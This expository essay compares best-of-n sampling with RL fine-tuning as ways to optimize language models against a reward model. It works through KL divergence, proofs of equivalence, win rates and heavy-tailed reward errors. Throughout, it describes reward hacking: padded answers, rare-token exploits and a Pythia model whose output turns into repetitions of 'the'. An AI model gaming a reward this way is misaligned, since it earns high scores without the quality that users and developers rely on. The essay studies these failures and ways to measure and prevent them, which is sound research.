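# What best-of-n experiments can and cannot reveal about overoptimization in reinforcement learning

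## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning as two ways to optimize against a reward model

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL) are two methods for getting higher-scoring responses from a language model. Both start from the same model and need a way to score responses, usually a second model called a reward model. Best-of-n draws several responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. RL changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so optimizing too hard with either method can produce responses that score higher but are worse. Best-of-n takes much less compute to run, so researchers often use it to study this failure and then apply the findings to RL. This is sound only to the extent that the two methods affect a model's responses in similar ways.

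### Reward models and overoptimization

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call this probability distribution a policy. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to train one. People or other models choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and training adjusts the scores so that the preferred response tends to score higher. In the standard version, the predicted probability that response A is preferred to response B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

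The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which best-of-n or RL optimizes. The gold reward is a score that represents true quality and is not optimized. Ideally, careful human judges would provide it, but they are too expensive to grade as many responses as these experiments need. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels.

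Answer length shows how proxy reward and gold reward can diverge. People comparing responses often prefer the longer one, frequently with good reason, since it tends to contain more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, and that reward models have favored length independently of content since the first language-model applications. When answers are optimized against such a reward model, the selected ones at first get longer because they include a missing step or a useful example, and gold reward rises along with proxy reward. Later they get longer through repetition and padding, which raises proxy reward but lowers gold reward.

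That second stage is overoptimization, in which further optimization still raises proxy reward but lowers gold reward. The gold-reward curve plots gold reward against the amount of optimization, and it typically rises to a peak and then falls. A padded answer is an example of an exploit, a kind of response that earns high proxy reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure.

The effect can be large. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, with a common RL algorithm against a reward with a length bias. The average answer on a benchmark of chat prompts grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant of the algorithm that rescales the reward to discourage needless length achieved at least comparable chat quality with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the extra tokens had added little quality. Removing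 the length preference altogether can make the reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two ways of suppressing the preference lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

Random error in the scores would not by itself explain a falling curve. Suppose proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected gold reward then rises linearly with proxy reward, but more slowly, because part of each gain in proxy reward is noise. If gold reward and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward, so more selection still helps. They attribute the actual decline mainly to responses that are off-distribution, meaning unlike those on which the reward model was trained.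 For example, longer answers tend to be better among ordinary answers, but this may not hold for answers longer than any in the training data, and the reward model has had no examples from which to learn that.

Two optimization methods can use the same reward model and still expose different errors in its scores when they give it different responses to score.

### What best-of-n does to the distribution of responses

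Best-of-n draws n independent responses to a prompt from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but still defines a new policy, because each possible response is returned with a definite probability that is easy to work out.

Replace each response's score by its quantile F, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantile of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given F only when all n draws do, which happens with probability F^n. Differentiating gives a density of n·F^(n−1). Under the starting model the density was 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile F by

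n·F^(n−1).

With n = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at the tenth percentile 1/250 as likely. The multiplier never exceeds n. It also depends only on a response's rank, so a response that scores slightly above all others gets the same boost as one that scores far above them.

How far has the new policy moved from the old one? The usual measure is the KL divergence: draw responses from the new policy, and average the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes each of them than the starting model did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n this is the average of log n + (n−1)·log F, and the average of log F for the winning response is −1/n. The result is

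KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest multiplier | Responses that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | top 37% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 64 | top 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1,000 | top 0.7% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,000 | top 0.02% |

Beyond the first few draws, each further nat costs about 2.7 times as many samples.

Language models produce discrete strings, though, and for these the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Many papers treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is not. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, and the true divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.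 The formula fails because once the n draws contain the same response several times, further draws add nothing.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long answers usually meet that condition. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.7 would have a probability of about 10^−31, while n² is only 3.6 billion even at n = 60,000. Short factual answers do not meet it, and on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at around n = 20. The error is always an overestimate, so a best-of-n curve plotted with the formula puts the method further from the starting model than it really is.

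### What reinforcement learning does

The RL methods commonly used on language models are policy-gradient methods. In each training step, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm compares each score with a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, and changes the weights to make responses that scored above the baseline more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The next step samples from the updated policy.

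PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO trains an additional model to predict the expected score. GRPO does without this model by drawing a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing each response's score with the group's scores. Both limit the size of a single update using the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability under the policy that generated the data. Once that ratio leaves a narrow range around 1 in the direction the update favors, they stop rewarding further movement. This limit applies to each round rather than the whole run, so small changes can accumulate over many rounds.

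To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability of response y under the starting model, π(y) for its probability under the trained policy, and r(y) for its proxy reward. Training then tries to maximize

average reward under π − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. A smaller β allows more optimization. This problem has an exact solution, the KL-regularized optimum:

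π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the formula with a small example in *The Invisible Leash*. A starting model answers correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When β is about 0.46, the formula multiplies the weight of correct answers by exp(1/β), or about 9, which raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. The weight of wrong answers stays at 0.9, so after renormalizing, the optimal policy is correct half of the time. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the factor to 148 and the accuracy to 94%.

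Training would end at the KL-regularized optimum if it solved the problem perfectly, but real runs may not reach it. Some runs don't even include the KL penalty in their objective. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in nearly all their runs, and Lambert notes that much recent training on reasoning tasks also drops it. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring responses, and what a run produces depends on its path and on when someone stops it. A theorem about the KL-regularized optimum therefore applies to RL only to the extent that the training run approaches that optimum.

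### Formal support and effective support

A policy's support is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. A language model computes the probability of each next token with a softmax, a function whose outputs are always positive, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, every finite string the generation rules permit has some probability. Truncated sampling is an exception. Top-p sampling, for instance, discards the least likely tokens at each position, which sets the probability of some strings to zero. Without truncation, neither best-of-n nor RL can strictly leave the starting model's support, because it already contains every permitted string, so it is not literally true that only best-of-n is confined to it. The KL-regularized optimum also stays within the support, because it multiplies starting probabilities, and a starting probability of zero would stay zero.

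In practice, best-of-n is limited to its effective support, the kinds of response likely to appear at least once in the samples drawn. If a kind of response has total probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1−s)^n. Here s is the probability of the whole kind rather than of a single string, because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely.

One of Lambert's examples of an exploit is the repetition of a rare token that happens to raise the score because of some quirk in the reward model's training. If one in a million responses from the starting model does this, the exploit is in the model's formal support, but best-of-1,000 would sample it on only about one prompt in a thousand. For an even chance of sampling it on a given prompt, n would have to be roughly 700,000. An experimenter who stopped at n = 1,000 would probably record a few odd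 outliers, or nothing.

Failing to find a response in a sample is therefore only weak evidence that the model can't produce it. Wu and colleagues calculate that when 8,192 draws contain no success, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. The same calculation applies to responses that exploit the reward model. RL also uses finite samples, and at its first step it has the same effective support as best-of-n with an equal number of draws. But each RL update changes the model, and therefore which responses are likely to appear in the next samples.

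### Why researchers use best-of-n as a stand-in

Best-of-n is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It requires no training run, and only n controls how strongly it optimizes, whereas an RL result may depend on the learning rate, the KL penalty, the size of the updates and the stopping time. Gao and colleagues warn, for example, that their finding about the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to such settings. Researchers can also calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n with a formula that is exact for continuous scores and close for long responses, while in RL they have to estimate it from samples.

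One batch of N responses is also enough to estimate the expected gold reward of best-of-n for every n up to N. If the responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy reward, the k-th response has the highest proxy reward in C(k−1, n−1) of the possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the average of the gold rewards, with each response weighted by the share of groups in which it ranks highest.

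OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, named after the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, recommends best-of-n for these reasons and applies it to WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. The best of 64 responses outperformed the RL-trained model, though the comparison was not quite even because making 64 attempts also meant visiting many more web pages.

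According to the same post, best-of-n is suitable for only a small amount of optimization because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI had typically been able to take RL to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 draws per prompt, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion. OpenAI also found that best-of-n achieved more optimization per nat than RL at small divergences, so the same KL divergence does not imply the same amount of optimization.

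Whether a best-of-n experiment can stand in for an RL run depends on whether the two methods share an optimum, whether their gold-reward curves have the same shape and peak in the same place, and whether they reach the same exploits. Best-of-n provably approaches the KL-regularized optimum under certain conditions, so the answer to the first question depends largely on whether real reward models and training runs meet those conditions. The three answers can differ because a gold-reward curve averages over many responses. Two methods could have nearly the same curve even if only one of them ever finds the rare response that the reward model scores absurdly high.

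## Proofs that best-of-n approaches the KL-regularized optimum

The best-of-n policy is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for one particular reward, even though best-of-n has no KL penalty and no β. Most of the theory relating best-of-n to RL concerns how far this result carries over to the reward that RL optimizes.

### The log-quantile identity

With continuous scores, best-of-n multiplies the starting probability of a response at quantile F by n·F^(n−1). The KL-regularized optimum multiplies it by exp(reward/β)/Z. Take log F as the reward and set 1/β = n − 1. Then

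exp(reward/β) = exp((n−1)·log F) = F^(n−1).

Z is the average of F^(n−1) under the starting model. F is uniform between 0 and 1 under that model, so Z = 1/n. The optimum's multiplier is therefore n·F^(n−1), the same as best-of-n's.

The reward log F doesn't depend on n, so drawing more samples amounts to optimizing the same reward with a weaker penalty. β is 1 at n = 2, 1/3 at n = 4 and 1/63 at n = 64. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) also give the version for discrete responses, where the same response can turn up twice among the n draws. This version adds a correction between 0 and (log n)/(n−1) to the reward, which is at most 0.07 at n = 64. They use the identity to train a model to imitate best-of-n. Part of their training objective is an ordinary policy-gradient update whose reward is a response's quantile, estimated by sampling from the starting model.

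Used as a reward, log F mostly penalizes bad responses and hardly distinguishes among good ones. It is 0 for the best response, −0.01 at the 99th percentile, −0.69 at the median and −4.6 at the first percentile. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that log F is more robust to exploits than the usual reward, both for this reason and because it depends on how the scores rank rather than on their size. That could help when a reward model gives a bad response an inflated score, but not when the inflated response would have ranked first anyway.

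### When the identity holds for the original reward

RL normally optimizes the score r itself. Adding a constant to a reward leaves the optimum unchanged, and multiplying the reward by a constant is equivalent to changing β. The two methods therefore coincide on the original score if log F is a linear function of r. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous scores they coincide in no other case. The condition is

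F(r) = exp((r − b)/s) for every r up to b,

where b is the highest possible score and s = (n−1)β. In other words, responses fall short of the ceiling b by an exponentially distributed amount with mean s. With s = 1, 63% of responses score within one point of the ceiling and 86% within two. Best-of-n preserves this shape and reduces the average shortfall to s/n. If the condition holds for one n it holds for all of them, with β = s/(n−1).

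Their example uses a model whose responses are numbers y, uniform between 0 and 1, with reward r(y) = b + (n−1)β·log y. Best-of-n returns the largest of n uniform numbers, which has density n·y^(n−1). The KL-regularized optimum weights each y by exp(r(y)/β), which is proportional to y^(n−1). Normalizing these weights gives the same density.

The condition holds only if scores have a hard ceiling and are most common right below it. A bell-shaped distribution of scores has neither property, and n then corresponds to a quite different β. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate match under what it calls strong assumptions, in which β is roughly σ/√(2 log n), where σ is the spread of the scores for the prompt. For σ = 1 and n = 1,000, this gives a β of about 0.27, compared with 0.001 for the reward log F. Researchers therefore need to know how the scores are distributed to work out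 which KL penalty a given n corresponds to.

For an arbitrary reward and a fixed n, best-of-n may not closely match the KL-regularized optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses in which best-of-n earns clearly less reward than the best policy at the same KL divergence until n reaches about 50. The size of the top reward matters in this example, but best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses.

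### A proof for long responses

Another way to prove equivalence is to let responses grow long. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) considers a simplified model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution p. Each token i has a reward rᵢ, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The KL budget is δ nats per token, or mδ in total.

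Under these assumptions, the KL-regularized optimum also draws its tokens independently, choosing token i with probability proportional to pᵢ·exp(rᵢ/β). Under best-of-n, the tokens depend on one another. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token responses and n = 2, in which the highest-reward token has a starting probability of 20%. Best-of-2 raises its probability at each position to 33%. If the positions were independent, both would hold that token 11% of the time, but they do so only 7.8% of the time, because a response with one such token can often win without a second. The two policies therefore can't be identical, and the proof has to show that they become similar in some weaker sense.

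The proof begins by setting n = exp(mδ). The KL divergence of best-of-n is then at most log n = mδ, so both policies stay within the same budget.

The chance that m independent tokens drawn from p have frequencies close to another distribution v is about exp(−m·KL(v ‖ p)). With exp(mδ) draws, best-of-n will almost certainly sample a response with frequencies close to any given v less than δ nats from p, and almost certainly none with frequencies much further away. It then keeps the response with the highest reward. The highest-reward distribution within δ nats of p is, by definition, the KL-regularized optimum for a single token. As m grows, the winning response's token frequencies and reward per token therefore converge to those of the optimum.

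What remains is to get from similar rewards to similar policies, and for this Yang and colleagues prove a lemma that doesn't depend on the assumptions about tokens. Let π* be the optimum at a budget of Δ nats, and let π be another policy that stays within the budget but earns ε less reward on average. Because log(π*/π₀) equals r/β − log Z,

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (average reward under π)/β + log Z.

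Putting π* in place of π makes the left side 0 and the first term on the right Δ. Subtracting that equation from the one above leaves

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − Δ + ε/β,

which is at most ε/β. A policy that nearly matches the optimum's reward on the same budget must therefore be close to the optimum itself. How close depends on β. A shortfall of 0.05 allows a divergence of at most 0.1 nats when β is 0.5, but up to 5 nats when β is 0.01.

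For best-of-n, the shortfall per token goes to zero. This proves the theorem that when n = exp(mδ), the KL divergence of best-of-n from the KL-regularized optimum, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows.

### Extending the proof to text with memory

Language models do not draw tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove the same limit for a Markov model, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, called the context. The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent contexts. The optimum is another Markov process, obtained by multiplying the probability of each transition between contexts by exp(its reward/β) and renormalizing. The counting argument is the same, except that it uses the frequencies of transitions instead of tokens.

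This removes the least realistic assumption in the original proof, but the setting still differs from a working language model in two ways. First, the proof needs the process to return to the same contexts many times so that the transition frequencies converge, which requires responses far longer than the model's context window. A modern model can usually attend to everything it has written so far, so it never returns to an earlier context within a response. Second, the assumption about the reward is restrictive. It allows a penalty for repeating a word within a few tokens, but a reward model generally gives the whole answer one score, which may depend on whether the conclusion follows from the opening paragraph.

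### The numerical checks

Both papers check their results on small examples. Yang and colleagues use a vocabulary of three tokens with starting probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, responses of ten tokens, and a budget of 0.11 nats per token, or 1.1 nats in total, which makes n about 3. They plot the average token frequencies of best-of-3 next to those of the optimum and call them "remarkably close". At this size the agreement is only rough. The optimum has a KL divergence of 1.1 nats, the full budget, while best-of-3 has at most log 3 − 2/3, or 0.43 nats. As a result, the optimum raises the share of the highest-reward token from 20% to 39%, and best-of-3 raises it to roughly 29%.

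Their other check found that the two methods agree even without long responses. They generated random starting probabilities and random rewards over K possible outputs, then compared the two policies at equal budgets for every n up to 1,000. The divergence between the policies never exceeded 0.01 nats with K above 1,000, and it stayed under 0.5 nats with K below 10.

The way the rewards were generated may explain much of this. In the paper's setup, the reward of an output is log q, where q is a second probability distribution that the paper describes only as random. One common way to make a random distribution is to draw uniform random numbers and rescale them to sum to 1. The logarithm of a uniform number has exactly the distribution that the exponential condition requires, so this method would guarantee near-perfect agreement for large K. Rescaling exponentially distributed numbers instead,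 which makes every possible q equally likely, gives a divergence of about 0.45 nats at n = 1,000 when K is very large. The figure of 0.01 therefore shouldn't be read as typical of arbitrary rewards.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar set out to explain the same observation. They replace the continuous uniform model in their example with d equally likely, evenly spaced values and keep the logarithmic reward. For n of at least 4 the divergence is then approximately

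n / (8(n−2)d²).

For n = 10 and d = 100, this is 0.000016 nats, and their plot of exact values at n = 10 follows the predicted decline. The result covers the step from continuous to discrete responses, but only for a reward chosen to satisfy the condition in the continuous case.

### What a vanishing gap per token allows

The theorems show that the divergence per token tends to zero, which is a much weaker result than the word "equivalent" suggests. For responses of m tokens, the total divergence could be √m nats and the theorems would still hold, since √m/m tends to zero. At m = 1,000 that is about 32 nats, so a typical best-of-n response could be e^32, or about 80 trillion, times as likely under best-of-n as under the optimum. Yang and colleagues write at one point that the divergence itself tends to zero, but they prove this only for the divergence per token.

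The actual gap in such a simple setting is far smaller than √m. If token rewards are independent and normal, standard formulas for the largest of n draws give a gap of about 0.9 nats for 100 tokens and 2 nats for 1,000, with δ = 0.1. The gap still grows with length, roughly as half the logarithm of m.

Two policies can also differ greatly in rare behaviour even when the divergence between them is small. Yang and colleagues show that the two methods agree on typical responses, and they conjecture that the probabilities of unusually high or low rewards shrink at the same exponential rates under both policies. Balasundaram and Rameshwar don't discuss this conjecture, but a bound in their proof refutes it as stated. Best-of-n returns a response with clearly below-typical reward only if all n draws have rewards that low. Since n grows exponentially with m, the probability of this is doubly exponentially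 small, on the order of exp(−exp(cm)) for some positive c. Yang and colleagues prove that the corresponding probability under the KL-regularized optimum is only exponentially small.

The rates also differ for unusually high rewards. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, while the optimum's multiplier keeps growing exponentially with the reward.

To see how large these differences are, take 100 tokens whose rewards are independent standard normal variables under the starting model, with δ = 0.1 and hence n of about 22,000. Normal rewards aren't bounded, as Yang and colleagues require, but they make the calculation easy. The total reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 10 before optimization, and afterwards:

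| | Best-of-22,000 | KL-regularized optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 40 | 45 |
| Chance of a total below 30 | about 10^−13 | 7% |
| Chance of a total above 55 | 0.04% | 15% |

Responses that score above 55 are more than 300 times as common under the optimum as under best-of-n, even though the averages are fairly close and best-of-n diverges from the optimum by only about 0.9 nats, or 0.009 per token. If an exploit lay in that region, a perfectly trained policy would produce it about one time in seven, while best-of-n would almost never return it.

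KL divergence also depends on its direction. In the theorems, the average is over responses that best-of-n returns, and the divergence depends on how likely those responses are under the optimum. Someone using best-of-n to anticipate RL needs the other direction, which averages over the trained policy's responses and depends on how likely best-of-n is to produce them. In that direction, the divergence in this example is about 17 nats, and at 200 tokens it is about 1,900. It grows exponentially with length, so it doesn't go to zero even when divided by m.

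### How large n has to be

The condition n = exp(mδ) is also hard to meet in practice. With δ = 0.1, it requires about 22,000 samples for a 100-token response and about 10^43 for a 1,000-token response.

An experiment with a fixed n is in a different regime. Best-of-1,000 on responses of 1,000 tokens has a budget of less than 0.007 nats per token, which in the independent-token model raises the average reward per token by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The theorem's criterion is too weak to be useful here, because best-of-1,000 is at most 5.9 nats from the starting model, or 0.006 per token, and so would also count as practically equivalent to the starting model.

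Best-of-n needs exponentially many samples because it selects among whole responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyzes the same kind of model, with independent tokens and additive reward, and shows that adjusting each token's probabilities separately gives exactly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as adjusting those of whole responses. However, sampling whole responses and keeping the best becomes less efficient as the responses get longer.

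### The ideal optimum, trained policies and gold reward

Every result so far compares best-of-n with the exact KL-regularized optimum, which real PPO and GRPO runs may not reach. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov et al., 2025) summarizes the theorem as showing that best-of-n is, under some assumptions, asymptotically equivalent to the optimal policy. That is accurate if "optimal policy" means the exact optimum rather than the policy a training run produces.

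There is good evidence that best-of-n and RL-trained policies differ. Yang and colleagues tried to explain why best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than RL does in practice. No policy can beat the KL-regularized optimum on that trade-off, so the RL runs that best-of-n outperformed must have fallen short of it. In those cases, a proof that best-of-n is close to the optimum is a reason to expect it to differ from the trained policies.

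Gold reward doesn't appear in these theorems either. If the total KL divergence between two policies is small, their average gold rewards must be similar. For a gold reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in averages to √(KL/2), which is 0.07 at a divergence of 0.01 nats. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1 and no longer constrains the difference, and the theorems allow far larger divergences than that for long responses.

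In the independent-token model, the token frequencies of best-of-n converge to those of the optimum as responses get longer, so any other score that adds up over tokens has the same limiting average per token under both. If gold reward were such a score, the two gold-reward curves would coincide for long responses, including any peak and decline. But real quality rarely adds up this way. For example, one wrong step can invalidate a proof however good the other steps are.

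### Near-optimal win rates at ordinary values of n

Another group of results requires neither long responses nor very large n, because it replaces the average reward with the win rate. The win rate is the probability that a response from the optimized policy outscores one from the starting model, with ties counting as half. Beirami and colleagues show that a policy's win rate is the average quantile of its responses. For best-of-n, the win rate is at most n/(n+1), and it is close to this bound when individual responses have low probability. This is because best-of-n gets n of n + 1 independent draws, the starting model gets the other, and each draw is equally likely to score highest.

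Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the policy with the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence and found that best-of-n is essentially equal to it. For continuous scores, that policy is the KL-regularized optimum with F itself as the reward. The gap is easy to calculate:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
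|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The win rate of best-of-n is less than one percentage point below that of the KL-regularized optimum at n = 2, and practically equal to it at n = 64. Researchers can therefore use best-of-n as a strong baseline for win rate at values of n for which they have enough compute.

Best-of-n can have a near-optimal win rate and still differ from the optimal policy. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three possible responses, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. The trade-off curves for best-of-n and the optimal policy nearly coincide. At n = 4, best-of-n wins 71.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the optimal policy at the same KL divergence. But best-of-4 returns the worst response 0.8% of the time, while the optimal policy returns it 4% of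 the time. The divergence of best-of-4 from the optimal policy is only 0.03 nats, yet that is enough to allow a fivefold difference in how often a rare response appears.

Win rate also discards the size of each score, which ordinary RL uses. A policy trained on the raw score will give up some win rate if a few responses score high enough to make up for it. Gui and colleagues' result would apply directly to RL only if the training reward were the quantile F or something close to it.

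All these comparisons score responses with the same reward model that selects them. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also consider the true reward. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate under minimal conditions, even when the reward model is learned and imperfect. Their proof uses the fact that best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the reward model's error in predicting wins and losses grows by at most a factor of n. An error of 1% on the starting model's responses could thus become 10% at n = 10, and at n = 100 the bound guarantees nothing. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking in their setting, and they propose a modified version that provably prevents it.

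## How reward size separates best-of-n from the KL-regularized optimum

Best-of-n uses a reward model's scores only to rank responses. In the KL-regularized optimum, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score, so a single badly inflated score can make the two policies diverge.

Suppose responses A and B are equally likely under the starting model. Under the KL-regularized optimum, A is exp((A's score − B's score)/β) times as likely as B. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on RL for image generators, uses this ratio to explain how a misaligned reward leads to worse outputs. Under best-of-n, only the responses' ranks matter, and A is (A's quantile/B's quantile)^(n−1) times as likely as B. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that going from n₁ to n₂ samples multiplies the probability of a response at quantile F by (n₂/n₁)·F^(n₂−n₁), so the effect of drawing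 more samples also depends only on rank. Doubling every score therefore leaves best-of-n unchanged but has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

### One erroneous score

Suppose one response has a starting probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 50. All other responses score between 0 and 5, and β is 1. The optimum multiplies the misscored response's weight by e^50, which raises it from 10^−6 to about 5 × 10^15. The other responses have a combined weight of at most e^5, or about 148, so the optimum returns the misscored response practically every time. Best-of-1,000 returns it in only about 0.1% of trials, because the response rarely appears among the 1,000 samples.

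If the erroneous score drops to 5.01, it is still the highest, so best-of-1,000 behaves exactly as before. Under the KL-regularized optimum, however, the weight of that response falls to 0.00015, while the other responses have a combined weight of at least 1. The table shows how often each method returns the erroneous response if the other scores are spread evenly between 0 and 5.

| Erroneous score | KL-regularized optimum, β = 1 | Best-of-1,000 |
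|---|---|---|
| 5.01 | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

Best-of-n isn't always the safer method. At a score of 5.01 it returns the error about 200 times as often as the optimum does.

The optimum changes abruptly because it maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence. Moving all probability onto a one-in-a-million response produces a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The optimum starts to concentrate on that response when its lead in score, divided by β, reaches roughly 13.8. For the optimum to return the error half of the time, β has to be about 3.4 if the score is 50 and about 0.0017 if it is 5.01. Best-of-n needs about 700,000 samples in both cases, so no fixed conversion between n and β can work for both.

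A stronger KL penalty would suppress the error, but the other responses would then score only slightly higher than the starting model's. With an erroneous score of 50, β has to be about 6.9 before the optimum returns the error as rarely as best-of-1,000 does. At that β, the optimum's other responses average 2.8, compared with 2.5 under the starting model and almost 5 under best-of-1,000.

Preference data barely constrain the size of very high scores. Under the standard training formula, a response that scores 10 points above another has a 99.995% chance of being preferred, and increasing the lead to 45 points adds less than 0.005 percentage points. A reward model could therefore fit its training comparisons almost equally well with either lead. But at β = 1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the KL-regularized optimum is e^35 times larger with the 45-point lead.

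A training run, unlike the exact optimum, would have to sample the erroneous response before it could reinforce it.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when errors of every size occur. They write proxy reward as gold reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally,

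e^(tx)·P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy has an average proxy reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. The proof constructs such a policy by taking all responses that score above a high threshold t and scaling up their combined probability to about c/t, where c is a chosen constant, while leaving everything else nearly unchanged. Because each of these responses scores above t, together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly their new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which it grew. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to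 zero as t rises.

The next table gives the approximate KL divergence needed to raise average proxy reward by 10 points in this way. For the power law, the chance that the reward exceeds x is 1/x³.

| Tail of the proxy reward | KL cost with t = 1,000 | KL cost with t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.1 nats | 0.0002 nats |
| Exponential | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| Standard normal | 5,000 nats | 5 million nats |

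Such a policy can barely raise gold reward if gold reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when the divergence is small. If gold reward is normally distributed, a policy with a divergence of 0.0002 nats can raise its average by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Average proxy reward can therefore grow without bound while average gold reward stays close to its level in the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

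With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the KL-regularized optimum doesn't exist. The average of exp(r/β) under the starting model is infinite for every β, so no constant Z can normalize the policy, and training could always improve its objective further. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the results linking best-of-n to the optimum assume bounded rewards. Best-of-n remains well defined because its formula uses only ranks. With the power law above, best-of-1,000 raises average proxy reward by about 12 points at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. The policies in the theorem achieve a similar gain with almost no KL divergence by making extremely rare responses far more than 1,000 times as likely, which best-of-1,000 can't do because it makes any response at most 1,000 times as likely.

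The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that the result of a real run depends on its training dynamics, and that reward and divergence could grow together, possibly along with gold reward. They did produce the failure once, using PPO to train Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a learned reward plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they consisted largely of that word, and proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

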